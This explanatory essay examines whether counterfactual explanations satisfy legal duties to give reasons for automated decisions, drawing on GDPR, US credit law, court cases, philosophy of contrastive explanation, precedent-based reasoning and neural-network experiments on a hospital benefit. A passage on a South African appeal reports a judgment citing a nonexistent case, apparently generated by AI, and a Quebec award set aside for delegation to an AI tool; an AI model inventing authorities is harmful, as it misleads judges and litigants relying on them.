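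Unlike Loomis, claimants in two other cases got a court to look beyond whether their own data were correct. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged secret performance scores that could lead to their dismissal. A federal judge allowed their due-process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify the scores. Each teacher's score also depended partly on other teachers' results, so it would have been hard to change one person's data and hold everything else constant. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho found that the state's tool for setting disabled people's care budgets was so unreliable that it violated due process.

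American law is more specific about credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The official commentary on the rules lets the lender give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The lender does not have to say how many more years would have been enough.

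The commentary also describes choosing the reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. This contrastive method compares the applicant with real successful applicants, and it can give a different answer from a search for the nearest change. If an applicant lost the most points for short residence but would have been approved with a slightly higher income, a letter that mentions only income would state a true counterfactual but be incomplete as a notice. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would be puzzled by its connection with creditworthiness.

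### The reasons a judge owes the parties

Judges had to give reasons long before algorithms became a concern. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a landlord wanted to end a tenant's lease because the tenant had installed gaming machines in his bar without permission. The tenant argued, among other things, that the landlord had sued too late. A Spanish appeal court ended the lease without addressing that point, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a fair hearing. Courts need not discuss every argument in detail, but this one could have decided the case. The counterfactual explanation "Without the gaming machines, you would have kept the lease" might have been true, but it would not have addressed whether the landlord sued too late.

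The South African High Court case *FJL v TGO* (2026) connects this duty with AI. A divorced father wanted to move his two children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge ordered that they stay at the private school and that the order take effect while the father tried to appeal. The judgment contained about a dozen citation errors. It attributed passages to the wrong cases and relied on a nonexistent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagon*.

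All three judges who heard the appeal upheld the order, and two of them declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote a separate opinion. She thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided by the application of law, and in her view the names of non-existent cases are not law. She wrote that other people must be able to find and check the authorities a court relies on, and that a judgment must reflect the judge's own considered view. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that this infringed the father's right.

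Opperman reconsidered the matter under genuine authorities and reached the same outcome, so in her view the order would have been the same without the false references. The order therefore stood, but she still thought that the acting judge had a case of professional misconduct to answer. She quoted a stricter ruling that India's Supreme Court had given a few weeks earlier, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*. The Indian judges would set aside any decision that relies on fabricated precedents, whether or not the precedents affected the result.

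A counterfactual would also have missed Opperman's answer to the father's argument about the children's schooling. He argued that the mother had acted unlawfully by putting the children back in the private school while his attempt to appeal was suspending the order, and that she could not rely on the resulting situation. Opperman answered that his own application to move the children had failed, so his earlier duty to pay for private schooling continued and the mother had done nothing unlawful. A lawyer's commentary published by ITWeb connects Opperman's opinion with a ruling by South Africa's Constitutional Court that judges must apply their reasoning to the material issues and reach a conclusion on them.

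The appeal judges agreed on the order but not on why it was right. The law allowed immediate enforcement only in "exceptional circumstances". Judge Wright, writing for the majority, took this to mean circumstances important enough to the children, however common. Opperman thought the circumstances had to be unusual. She wrote that children change schools every day, and that this case was exceptional because the father had caused the crisis by stopping the fees.

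If the ex-husband had run out of money through no fault of his own, Wright might well have enforced the order anyway, but Opperman's main ground would have disappeared. Both judges made the same order, but a lawyer advising the next divorced couple would need to know which rationale the court had adopted. An AI advisor that drafts rulings would have to supply that rationale, and the judge would have to accept it as her own. According to the commentary in ITWeb, a Quebec court has already set aside an arbitrator's award because invented authorities showed that he had in effect delegated the decision to an AI tool.

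The table compares these duties. The last column assumes that the person receives one true counterfactual statement and nothing else.

| Source of the duty | Decisions covered | What the person should receive | Could a counterfactual alone be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including some scores on which others rely strongly | An intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, including which of her data the system used | Possibly, if it shows how variations in her data would have changed the result; a single change may be too little |
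| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system, even if a human decides; usable now or from December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, because it omits the system's role |
| Due process under *Loomis* | Sentences in Wisconsin that use COMPAS scores | A chance to check the input data, and independent reasons for the sentence; the judge receives warnings about the score | No, and the court did not require one |
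| US credit notices | Refusals and other adverse decisions by lenders | The specific principal reasons | Only if it covers every principal reason |
| Judicial duty to give reasons | Court rulings | The law, its application to the facts, and answers to the material arguments | No, though it can help to state one of the grounds |

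## When does "it would have come out differently" amount to a reason?

The office would not have refused the woman of 58 if she had never applied for the hospital benefit, but no judge would accept her application as a ground for refusal. "If she had been 60, the office would have granted the benefit" has the same form, yet it comes close to stating the legal ground. An event depends on many things, and philosophers have long argued about which of them explain it, usually using examples such as fires or journeys rather than legal rulings. Their answers help an office decide what to put in its letter, but what a decision depended on can differ from what justifies it in law.

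### Lewis and the nearest world

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of when a counterfactual is true. Roughly, "if A were so, C would be so" is true if some possible world with both A and C is more similar overall to the actual world than any world with A but without C. Lewis believed that other possible worlds are as real and concrete as ours, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, most philosophers today prefer to use the framework without that belief.

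On this account, adding a condition to a true counterfactual can make it false. The woman would have received the benefit if she had been 60, but not if she had also had £3,200 in savings, because the rule requires less than £3,000. The rule itself doesn't have this problem, since anyone who meets all six conditions is eligible whatever else is true of her. The counterfactual in the letter holds only for her file as it stood. If she inherits enough money to put her over the savings limit, turns 60 and applies again, the office can refuse her even though its first letter was true.

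Lewis also built a theory of causation on counterfactuals. In the simplest case, one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. By that measure the refusal depends on her age, but it also depends on the fact that she applied and that somebody created the benefit. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, starts from the same difficulty, that the spark and the oxygen both caused the fire but normally only the spark explains it. He mentions the idea that changes explain an event and standing conditions don't. That would give the wrong answer here, because filing an application is a change, while being 58 is more like a standing condition.

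### What the foil selects

The question itself may determine which causes matter. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. On his account, such a question has a topic (the fact to explain), a contrast class of alternatives, and a relevance relation (the kind of connection the questioner wants to hear about). Its wording often leaves the alternatives open. In an example from Khalifa, asking why Jane did well in chemistry could mean asking why she did well rather than John, or why she did well in chemistry rather than biology, and these need very different answers.

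A fact common to both the outcome and the foil doesn't explain why one occurred rather than the other. Hilton (1991) points out that the war between the United States and Japan was necessary for the dropping of the atom bomb, but it explains nothing if the questioner is comparing the bombing with a scenario in which the two countries are also at war. Similarly, the woman's application doesn't explain why she didn't get the benefit, because she would have had to apply to get it too.

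Lewis used his own 1979 visit to Melbourne as an example. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University in Melbourne had invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would equally have been a cause of a trip to any of the others.

Lipton objected that Lewis's condition can be met without explaining the choice. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still belong only to the history of the Melbourne trip, but it would no longer explain why he went there rather than to Oxford. Lipton's Difference Condition, which Miller (2018) quotes, therefore requires a cause of the actual outcome and the absence of a corresponding event in the foil's history. Here the cause is Monash's invitation, and the absent event is an invitation from Oxford. Lipton compared this to John Stuart Mill's method of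 difference, in which an investigator compares a case where the effect occurs with a similar one where it doesn't. A paired-case test works the same way, except that the tester writes the second case.

Suppose now that the office must defer any claim with a missing document. If the woman asks, "Why did you refuse my claim rather than grant it?", the answer is her age. The completeness of her file does not answer this question, because a successful claim would also have been complete. If she asks, "Why did you refuse my claim rather than defer it?", the answer is that no document was missing, so the office had nothing to wait for. Her age does not answer this second question, because the office would have deferred an incomplete claim from a woman of 58.

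Van Fraassen's relevance relation also matters. He illustrates his theory with a story about a guest who asks why a tower casts such a long shadow over a terrace. The host explains the shadow by the tower's height, which he says he chose in memory of Marie Antoinette. A maid instead explains the height by the shadow, telling the guest that the host killed a woman he loved and made the tower that high so that its shadow would cover the terrace every evening.

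A claimant's "why did you refuse me?" is similarly ambiguous, because she may want to know what in her file changed the software's output or which legal ground supports the refusal. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen sets no adequate limit on what can count as relevant. The law sets a limit for the question about legal grounds, since only legally material facts can answer it, but the question about the software's output has no such limit, and the true answer may be a fact such as her postcode.

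### Ruben's objection

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben argued in 1987 that contrastive explanations need no separate theory, because an explanation of why P happened rather than Q consists of ordinary explanations of why P happened and why Q did not. Dennis Temple similarly held that "P rather than Q" means no more than "P and not Q".

The objection is particularly strong for legal decisions, because their outcomes exclude one another. If the office refused the claim, it neither granted nor deferred it. A complete explanation of the refusal would contain all six conditions, the facts, and the rule on missing documents, and the woman could use it to answer any "rather than" question.

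Lipton denied that the contrast and the conjunction are equivalent. A standard example in this debate is paresis, a late complication of syphilis. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, that explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis. It hardly explains why Smith developed it, since most people with syphilis never do. The example depends on chance or unknown causes, and applying a written rule to known facts involves neither.

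The output of some AI advisors depends partly on chance. A language model given the same file ten times might draft four refusals and six awards. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that a hypothesis cannot explain why one thing happened rather than another if it makes the first no more probable than the second. By that standard, the facts in the file cannot explain why a particular draft refuses the claim rather than granting it, and the office would mislead the claimant by citing one of those facts as the reason.

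Ruben seems right that the contrast adds no legal ground that a complete explanation would lack. But it helps identify what a person does not understand. As Miller notes, people tend to ask contrastive questions when they expected something else, so the foil shows which part of the matter confuses them. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, use Ruben's later distinction between full and partial explanations and observe that people who ask for explanations of AI want partial ones. They recommend contrastive, selective explanations, given in a dialogue where the person can ask again. An auditor, however, needs something much closer to Ruben's complete explanation.

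*What Are the Pragmatics of Explanation?* (2020) argues against the view that an explanation's truth depends on the foil and on what the context makes relevant. If that is correct, the woman's age explains the refusal whatever she asked, and her question determines only whether mentioning her age is helpful.

### Two sufficient grounds for one refusal

All these accounts become harder to apply when the woman of 58 also has £3,200 in savings. She meets the other four conditions.

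| Age | Savings | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | £3,200 | Refusal |
| 60 | £3,200 | Refusal |
| 58 | £2,900 | Refusal |
| 60 | £2,900 | Benefit |

Neither change alone reverses the refusal. Lawyers usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. By that test, neither her age nor her savings caused the refusal, although each is enough to justify it. This is called overdetermination. In the standard example from negligence law, two people each start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned without his fire, but if a court accepted this defence from both, the owner could not recover damages from either.

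In 1985 the American legal scholar Richard Wright developed an answer from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Lawyers call this the NESS test. One such set for the refusal contains the woman's sex, her age and the rule on pension age, but not her savings. This set is sufficient because nobody below pension age qualifies. It would not be sufficient without her age, so her age is a cause. Her savings are also a cause, because they are necessary to a second sufficient set, made up of her savings and the capital limit. Each set must leave out the other ground, because a set containing both would still be sufficient if either one were removed.

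Grants can be overdetermined too. The rule requires four of the last five contributions, and a woman who has paid all five would still qualify if she had missed any one. Under a but-for test, no single contribution mattered, but under NESS each one counts because it and three others make up the four she needs.

Anyone can see from a written rule which sets are sufficient, but a learned model provides no such list. To prove that being a woman of 58 is sufficient for the model to refuse a claim, a tester would have to hold age and sex fixed and vary everything else. The artificial claims that Steging and colleagues used have 64 features, so even if each had only two possible values, the other 62 would give more than four billion billion combinations. Testing a sample of them might reveal an exception but could not prove that none exists.

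A simpler reply is to report both changes together: "If you had been 60 and had less than £3,000, you would have received the benefit." A search for the nearest counterfactual can find this combination unaided, and Wachter and colleagues explicitly allow changes to several variables.

Miller reaches a similar result with a causal model. In his account, a contrastive explanation pairs the actual values of some variables with values that would have produced the foil. In one of his examples, two changes produce the foil only together, so he treats them as a joint cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues take an everyday version from Miller's earlier work. Someone who believes that a six-legged, four-winged creature is a bee will accept that it is a spider only if it has both eight legs and no wings. They ask whether that belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings or weakly on both, and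 conclude that a method that gives each feature a single weight cannot express the answer.

The office has to word the joint change carefully, because an applicant might think that either half would be enough, spend £300 and apply again at 58. The letter should add that each fact alone was sufficient for the refusal. If the applicant asks, "Was it my age or my savings?", she is assuming that there was only one ground. The right response is what van Fraassen calls a correction, which denies something the question presupposes.

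Both grounds can matter later even if neither would change today's outcome. Suppose a clerk typed £3,200 when she had £2,300. Correcting the error would not get her the benefit now, so an official might see no point in it. But if the error remained when she turned 60, it would lose her the benefit. A letter that mentioned only pension age would have given her no reason to check the figure.

The case is harder when only one of the grounds is lawful. Suppose the system refuses everyone under pension age and everyone of the claimant's religion, and she is under pension age. Changing only her religion would not reverse the refusal, so a but-for test would suggest that religion played no part, but it would count as a cause of the output under the NESS test.

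Whether the refusal stands is a further legal question. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to rehire a teacher, partly because he had called a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. The United States Supreme Court treated the call as protected speech, but held that the board could still win by showing that it would have made the same decision without the call. That test may settle a dispute about one teacher, but an auditor cannot use it to excuse the benefits system, because the next claimant of that religion may be 60, and religion could then change the outcome.

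### Dependence without a legal ground

Wachter and colleagues took their definition from the theory of knowledge, where some philosophers require a belief to be sensitive to the truth, meaning that the person would not hold it if it were false. For the office, this would mean not believing the woman ineligible if she were eligible. The paper's definition instead says that the person would not hold the belief if some other fact were different. Such a statement can be true of a system that decides by postcode, but a postcode is no legal ground for refusing anyone.

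A counterfactual about a material fact can also fall short, because it leaves out the rule. "At 60 you would have received the benefit" is true if pension age is 60 for women. The letter would be the same, and still true, if pension age were 60 for everyone, or 59, or if the system awarded points for each year of age and she was two years short of the total.

"The pension age for a woman is 60, and you are 58" is much more useful to her. It commits the office to treating other women of 58 the same way, and her lawyer can check whether the age is right, whether the law has changed and whether there is an exception. In the overdetermined case, each ground justifies the refusal even though changing it alone would not change the outcome. A decision's dependence on a fact is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for that fact to justify the decision.

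### What the claimant cannot look up

A person who wants to contest a decision may still need to know what the decision depended on more than she needs to know the legal rule. She or an adviser can look up the rule in public sources, for example that pension age for a woman is 60, but only someone with access to the system can find out how it handled her file.

Wachter and colleagues use errors in records to make the practical case for counterfactual explanations. They read the GDPR as not requiring an organisation to say which records most influenced a decision, so a person might have to check tens of thousands of entries. The CJEU's later ruling for CK gives her more than that reading did, but even if she has a full list of her data, she still benefits from knowing where to look first. If a lender says that a higher income would have got her the loan, she can check the income it recorded.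 Wachter and colleagues accept that she might also want to know why the system treats income as relevant, but they do not think she needs to know this to contest a decision based on a wrong figure.

How far this argument goes depends on what happens when she objects. Wachter and colleagues describe four possibilities. A human might decide the case afresh and disregard the algorithm, or decide after considering both its assessment and her objections. A person might instead check the inputs and processing before the system decides again, or the system might issue a new decision with no human involved.

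They concede that in the first of these, an explanation of the original decision would have no practical effect on the new one. If a tribunal hears a claimant's case afresh, she mainly needs legal arguments and evidence. If the same system will process her file again, a legal argument is unlikely to change its output but a corrected entry might, so she needs to know which entries the output depends on, including those that matter only in combination.

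In the same paper, Wachter and colleagues say that the counterfactuals they propose may be insufficient where understanding the rationale of a decision is important. They also say that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for fairness or racial bias.

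## Can precedents supply the cases to compare with?

A tester can use the hospital benefit's rule to work out how any change to a claim should affect the outcome. Many legal questions have no such rule. To decide whether a company misused a rival's trade secret, a court may have to weigh how the company got the information, how carefully the rival guarded it and who else knew it. For such questions, past decisions are the best evidence of what would have happened on different facts, and lawyers already use them this way.

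### Distinguishing a precedent and varying the facts

Suppose a plaintiff claims that a competitor misused her trade secret, and she cites an earlier case that another plaintiff won. The competitor can distinguish the precedent by showing that her claim is weaker. He might point out that the earlier defendant, unlike him, got the secret by deceit, or that she, unlike the earlier plaintiff, told outsiders about her secret. His argument is a contrastive explanation of why she should lose when the earlier plaintiff won, with a real decision as its foil.

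Differences that strengthen her claim don't help him. If the earlier plaintiff had told outsiders and she had not, the precedent would support her even more strongly. But a distance-based search would count the disclosure as an equally large difference whichever plaintiff had made it.

Lawyers also argue about facts that no court has ruled on. If the earlier plaintiff won after telling 20 outsiders, a judge might ask whether she would have won after telling 200. A program can answer a counterfactual question about a learned model just by running the model again, but counsel has to answer the judge with a legal argument.

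In the 1980s, Rissland and Ashley developed HYPO, a program that modelled these moves for American trade-secret law. According to *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022), HYPO could cite a precedent, distinguish it, produce a counterexample with the opposite outcome and generate hypothetical cases. Research in this tradition describes a case by its factors, which are legally relevant facts that each tend to favour one side. For example, deceit by the defendant favours the plaintiff, and disclosure to outsiders favours the defendant. HYPO itself used dimensions, such as the number of outsiders told, which can take a range of values. Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson note that the later CATO project used factors.

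### What one precedent settles

HYPO produced arguments for both sides, whereas John Horty worked out when only one outcome is consistent with a court's past decisions. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) restates his theory. In his reason model, a precedent consists of the factors present, the outcome and the court's reason, which is a set of factors favouring the winner. The decision implies that this reason outweighs all the factors on the losing side.

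Let X be the reason and C the loser's factors in the precedent. Let P and Q be the factors for the same two sides in a new case. The new case must go the same way if

X ⊆ P and Q ⊆ C

If a new case contains every factor in the precedent's reason, and the side that lost the precedent has no new factors in its favor, the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. The same outcome then follows a fortiori. Horty's result model works in the same way but treats all the winner's factors in the precedent as the reason.

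In this example, two factors favor the plaintiff, the defendant's deceit and the plaintiff's security measures, and two favor the defendant, that the information was available elsewhere and that the plaintiff disclosed it. The only precedent involved deceit, security measures and disclosure. The plaintiff won, and the court gave the deceit as its reason.

| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
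|---|---|---|
| Deceit, security measures | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
| Deceit, disclosure | Open | Plaintiff must win |
| Security measures, disclosure | Open | Open |
| Deceit, security measures, available elsewhere | Open | Open |

Four factors can combine in 16 ways. This precedent settles four of them under the reason model and two under the result model. In the other combinations, a court can decide either way without contradicting it. But a court that found against a deceived plaintiff because she had disclosed the secret would contradict the precedent, since the two decisions would rank deceit and disclosure in opposite orders.

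### Which facts suffice, and which would change the outcome?

Liu and colleagues treat a set of precedents as a classifier that takes the factors of a case and returns "plaintiff", "defendant" or "undetermined". They prove that the precedents are consistent exactly when some classifier can reproduce them all without ever taking a win away from a side whose case becomes stronger. This lets them apply two definitions from research on explaining classifiers:

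- An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts in the case that suffices for the outcome, whatever the other facts are.
- A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of facts whose joint reversal changes the outcome.

A set is minimal if no smaller part of it would do. The facts include absences, such as the absence of security measures.

The new case involves deceit and disclosure, but no security measures, and the information was not available elsewhere. Under the reason model, the plaintiff must win. To find the abductive explanation, one can start with all four facts and drop any that are unnecessary. The disclosure can go, because a plaintiff who had kept her secret would have a stronger case, and so can the lack of security measures. The deceit has to stay, because it was the court's reason. The unavailability elsewhere also has to stay, because nothing in the precedent shows that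 deceit outweighs availability. The abductive explanation is therefore {deceit, not available elsewhere}.

Each of these two facts is also a contrastive explanation. Reversing either makes the outcome undetermined, while reversing the other two facts, separately or together, has no effect. These explanations are weaker than ordinary counterfactuals. If the information had been available elsewhere, the precedent would no longer have required the plaintiff to win, but she might still have won. To conclude that she would have lost, we need another precedent, perhaps one in which a plaintiff lost because the information was available elsewhere, despite both deceit and security measures.

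Neither definition requires a distance measure, but the two give different sets of facts when an outcome has more than one sufficient ground. Suppose another court had found that security measures alone outweigh disclosure, and that a third plaintiff can show both deceit and security measures against disclosure. She has two abductive explanations, {deceit, not available elsewhere} and {security measures, not available elsewhere}. These list her grounds separately, much as the NESS test does for the woman with two grounds against her. Her contrastive explanations are {not available elsewhere} and {deceit, security measures}. The second includes both grounds because removing only one of them would not change the outcome.

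### Citing training cases to explain a model

The data used to train a model also consist of cases with known outcomes. Prakken and Ratsma treat these cases as precedents to explain the outputs of a model they cannot inspect. Their method takes an output as given and constructs an argument about it. One side cites one of the most similar training cases with the same outcome. The other side points out differences between that case and the current one or cites a counterexample, and the first side replies that the differences don't matter.

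Suppose a competitor bribed an employee to get the secret of the plaintiff's product, which anyone could have reverse-engineered, and a model finds for the plaintiff. In the closest precedent for the plaintiff, the defendant used deceit, and the information was available elsewhere. The side defending the output can argue that bribery and deceit are both questionable ways to get a secret, and that in both cases others could have obtained the information anyway. If the user accepts both comparisons, the adapted precedent requires the model's outcome. If she rejects either, she has a specific objection to the output.

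Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on three datasets, none of them about law: edible and poisonous mushrooms, telecom customers who stayed or left, and applicants to a master's programme. They counted a case as conflicting if another case had the opposite outcome and the first case's features favoured that opposite outcome at least as strongly. They also trained models and checked how many right and wrong predictions had a matching precedent, meaning a case with the same outcome that an opponent could not distinguish.

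| Data | Cases | Cases without a conflict | Right predictions with a matching precedent | Wrong predictions with a matching precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Telecom customers | 7,032 | 48.4% | 96.9% | 93.5% |
| Master's applicants | 500 | 79.8% | 95.1% | 68.8% |

The researchers left the mushroom dataset out of the last test because several models made no errors on it. For telecom customers, a matching precedent was nearly as common for wrong predictions as for right ones, so it hardly helped a user tell them apart. Someone also has to choose which precedent to show, since each case had on average between 77 and 106 equally good ones, depending on the dataset.

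A warning that precedents conflict may be more useful than the citation. On the telecom data, the best model scored 0.89 on a standard accuracy measure when precedents did not conflict and 0.72 when they did.

### Looking for contradictions in COMPAS

An auditor can also use the a fortiori rule to check whether a system's scores are consistent. A defendant who is no riskier than another on any input should not get a higher risk score. This check resembles a paired-case test, except that it compares real people instead of edited files.

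Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, ran this check on 11,671 records from a Florida county, published by the news organisation ProPublica. Only 0 to 14% of the risk scores were consistent with the rest, depending on the type of score and how the researchers ordered the inputs. They think the main cause of the inconsistency is missing data. COMPAS also uses information that ProPublica did not obtain, such as drug problems, so a defendant who looks less risky on age and prior offences may have a higher score for a reason the data don't show. A tester who edits one fact in a complete file avoids this problem.

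They got a very different result for the level of supervision that COMPAS recommends, which depends mainly on risk scores in the dataset. 84% of the recommendations were consistent when they used the raw scores, and 100% were consistent when they used the same scores converted to a scale from 1 to 10. That should be impossible, because a correct conversion preserves the order of the scores and so cannot remove a contradiction. For example, one man with a raw score of 0.11 had a converted score of 8, while another with a raw score of 0.14 had a 7. They could not tell whether the conversion was faulty, had used several scales, or had been correct before someone entered the scores wrongly.

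Consistency does not show that a system follows the law, since a system that refused every claim would never contradict itself. The check also depends on which outcome each input is assumed to support. Van Woerkom and colleagues assumed, in line with research on reoffending, that being male supports a higher risk score. A system that gave men higher scores just for being men would therefore pass the check, even if the law prohibited this.

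### Who assigns the factors?

Before anyone can apply these methods to rulings, a person or program has to read each ruling and list its factors. The parties may dispute a factor, such as whether the defendant deceived the plaintiff. Some models also group facts under broader findings, so bribery and deceit might both support a finding of improper means. Bench-Capon, who devised the hospital benefit, objected that such models ignore how strongly each fact supports the finding. Prakken and van Woerkom (2025) dispute this criticism in *Defending the hierarchical result models of precedential constraint*.

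Each factor also needs a direction, which Prakken and Ratsma set automatically according to which outcome the feature went with in the data. If an office had often refused claimants of a certain religion, this procedure would make that religion a factor favouring refusal. Citing a precedent could then make an extra-legal factor look like a legitimate similarity between two cases.

Some facts can favor either side, depending on the other facts in the case. In *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) repeat an example in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging but together may be a reason to go. Distance in the hospital benefit can also count for or against the claimant, so a model that assumed it always counted against would draw wrong conclusions from correct precedents.

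Conflicting precedents are another problem. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2023) compares three ways of handling cases with the same features but different outcomes when predicting whether COMPAS defendants would reoffend. Average accuracy across the settings tested was 49% with the conflicting cases kept, 57% with them removed and 64% with the majority outcome used. Majority voting may be sensible for prediction, but a lawyer would want to know which court was higher and whether one ruling had overruled the other. Horty's definition of a precedent, given above, includes neither the court nor the date.

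### Can a citation explain a decision made in another way?

If a system refused the 58-year-old woman only because of her postcode, an official could still defend the refusal by citing the lawful refusal of a 59-year-old woman whose case was otherwise the same.

Prakken and Ratsma accept that their method justifies an output and may bear no relation to how the model reached it. They also respond to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who worries that a separate explanation model that is less accurate than the original could distract users from correct predictions, and who recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. They reply that their method does not make competing predictions. It shows the user what she would have to accept for the model's output to be justified, or that the output would contradict the precedents if they require the opposite outcome. This is useful to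 a judge deciding whether to follow the advice, but it wouldn't help an auditor discover the postcode.

Prajescu and Confalonieri defend argument-based explanation more broadly. They think it suits law because legal conclusions depend on values and remain open to challenge, and because it gives people arguments they can answer. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test this in courts.

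Another response is to use the argument from past cases to make the decision. Paulino-Passos and Toni's program starts from a default outcome. A past case with the opposite outcome can override that default if the new case shares its more specific features, and a still more specific case can override that one. An explanation in terms of these cases is faithful, because the program used them to reach the outcome. On the COMPAS data, the program was only slightly less accurate than decision trees, which classify cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. It was right about 66% of the time, compared with 67 to 68% for the trees. On 2,000 artificial claims for the hospital benefit, both methods were right more than 99% of the time, although the researchers did not examine in depth whether the program had learned the six conditions.

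## Can a model give the right rulings on the wrong grounds?

High accuracy does not show that a program has learned the rule. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) trained small neural networks to decide claims for a hospital benefit. He found that they could decide more than 99% of claims correctly without having learned two of the benefit's six conditions.

Lawyers call a concept open-textured if nobody has fully settled in advance how it applies. Neural networks seemed a promising way to learn such concepts from past cases without an expert to analyse them. Bench-Capon tested networks on a rule he wrote himself, showing them only claims and outcomes, because with a real open-textured concept nobody could have said for certain whether a network had found the right grounds. He also ran similar experiments with blurred limits instead of sharp ones, with broadly the same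 results.

### Two missing conditions

Bench-Capon generated 2,400 training claims, half of them eligible. Of the other 1,200, 200 were certain to fail the age condition, 200 the spouse condition, and so on for all six conditions. He filled in the remaining facts at random, so most of these claims failed other conditions too. His three networks had one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the input and the output). On 2,000 new claims of the same kind, they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

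He tested what the networks had learned about age by giving them claims that met every other condition and varying the age from 0 to 100 for each sex. The networks with one and two hidden layers granted the benefit to men and women of almost any age. The third network, the least accurate of the three, responded to age and sex, but it granted the benefit to people who were far too young and put the gap between men's and women's qualifying ages at 15 years instead of five. None of the networks had learned the distance condition, and they granted the benefit at any distance, whether the spouse was an in-patient or an out-patient.

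A network with these gaps makes a mistake only when a claim fails a condition it has missed and meets all those it has learned. Bench-Capon estimated that this would happen in 25 of 2,400 claims, an accuracy he put at 98.95%. Of the 1,200 ineligible claims, 800 are certain to fail one of the four conditions the network has learned, so it refuses them correctly. The other 400 are certain to fail only age or distance. If half of them also fail any given learned condition by chance, the first condition rules out 200, the second 100 of those left, the third 50 and the fourth 25, leaving 25 wrongly granted.

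The true figure may be even higher. Steging and colleagues, who rebuilt the data in 2021, give an average of 4.1 failed conditions for each ineligible claim. In their version, a claim with random entries has a 19% chance of showing enough contributions, a 30% chance of showing low enough savings, a 50% chance of coming from a spouse, and a 50% chance of coming from someone in the UK. About 1.4% of such claims pass all four conditions, so a network that ignored age and distance would get about six claims in 2,400 wrong and score 99.8%.

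### Claims that fail only one condition

A woman of 70 who meets every condition and lives 40 miles from the hospital where her husband is an in-patient is eligible. If she lived 60 miles away and nothing else changed, the office would have to refuse her. A network that never learned the distance condition would grant both claims, so it fails this should-change test. The ordinary test data rarely include a claim that fails only on distance, because a randomly generated claim that fails on distance usually fails another condition too.

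When Bench-Capon tested the networks on data in which each ineligible claim failed exactly one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. Granting every claim would have scored about 50%. A network that ignored two conditions and applied the other four perfectly would have scored about 83%, so these networks probably applied some of those four badly as well.

The same gaps can produce a misleading counterfactual explanation. Suppose a network that ignores age refuses the woman of 58 who has £3,200 in savings. The refusal is correct, and the nearest change that would reverse it is reducing her savings to below £3,000. The explanation "With less than £3,000, you would have received the benefit" is true of the network but false under the law, because she would still be too young. An official who knew the rule could tell from this explanation that the network had missed the age condition,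 but the claimant might have no reason to doubt it.

Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on claims in which every refusal had a single cause. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two now scored about 98% on the single-failure test and still scored about 99% on the ordinary one. The simplest network scored 99.25% on the ordinary test both before and after retraining, so that score did not show that its grounds had improved. Those grounds were still imperfect, because women now qualified from about 45 and men from about 50. The five-year gap was right, but both ages were 15 years too low.

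An office that trains a network on its own files can't easily tell which kind of data it has. Bench-Capon thought people mostly claim benefits they have some chance of getting, so in real files, refused claims might fail on only one or two conditions, and by a small margin. That would make the files more like his second training set. But he cautioned that the argument depends on claimants understanding the conditions.

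### More data or better data?

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software, partly to find out whether the original networks had been trained on too few claims. They trained some networks on 2,400 claims and others on 50,000. They also turned Bench-Capon's check into a general method, in which a tester varies one condition at a time after the system has reached good enough ordinary accuracy.

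In one constructed set of 40,000 claims for the benefit, only age and sex affected eligibility, and in another only distance and type of patient did. The table gives average accuracy over 50 runs for the networks with one hidden layer. In the "single-failure" data, each ineligible claim fails exactly one condition.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex test | Distance and patient test |
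|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary claims | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 single-failure claims | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary claims | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 single-failure claims | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

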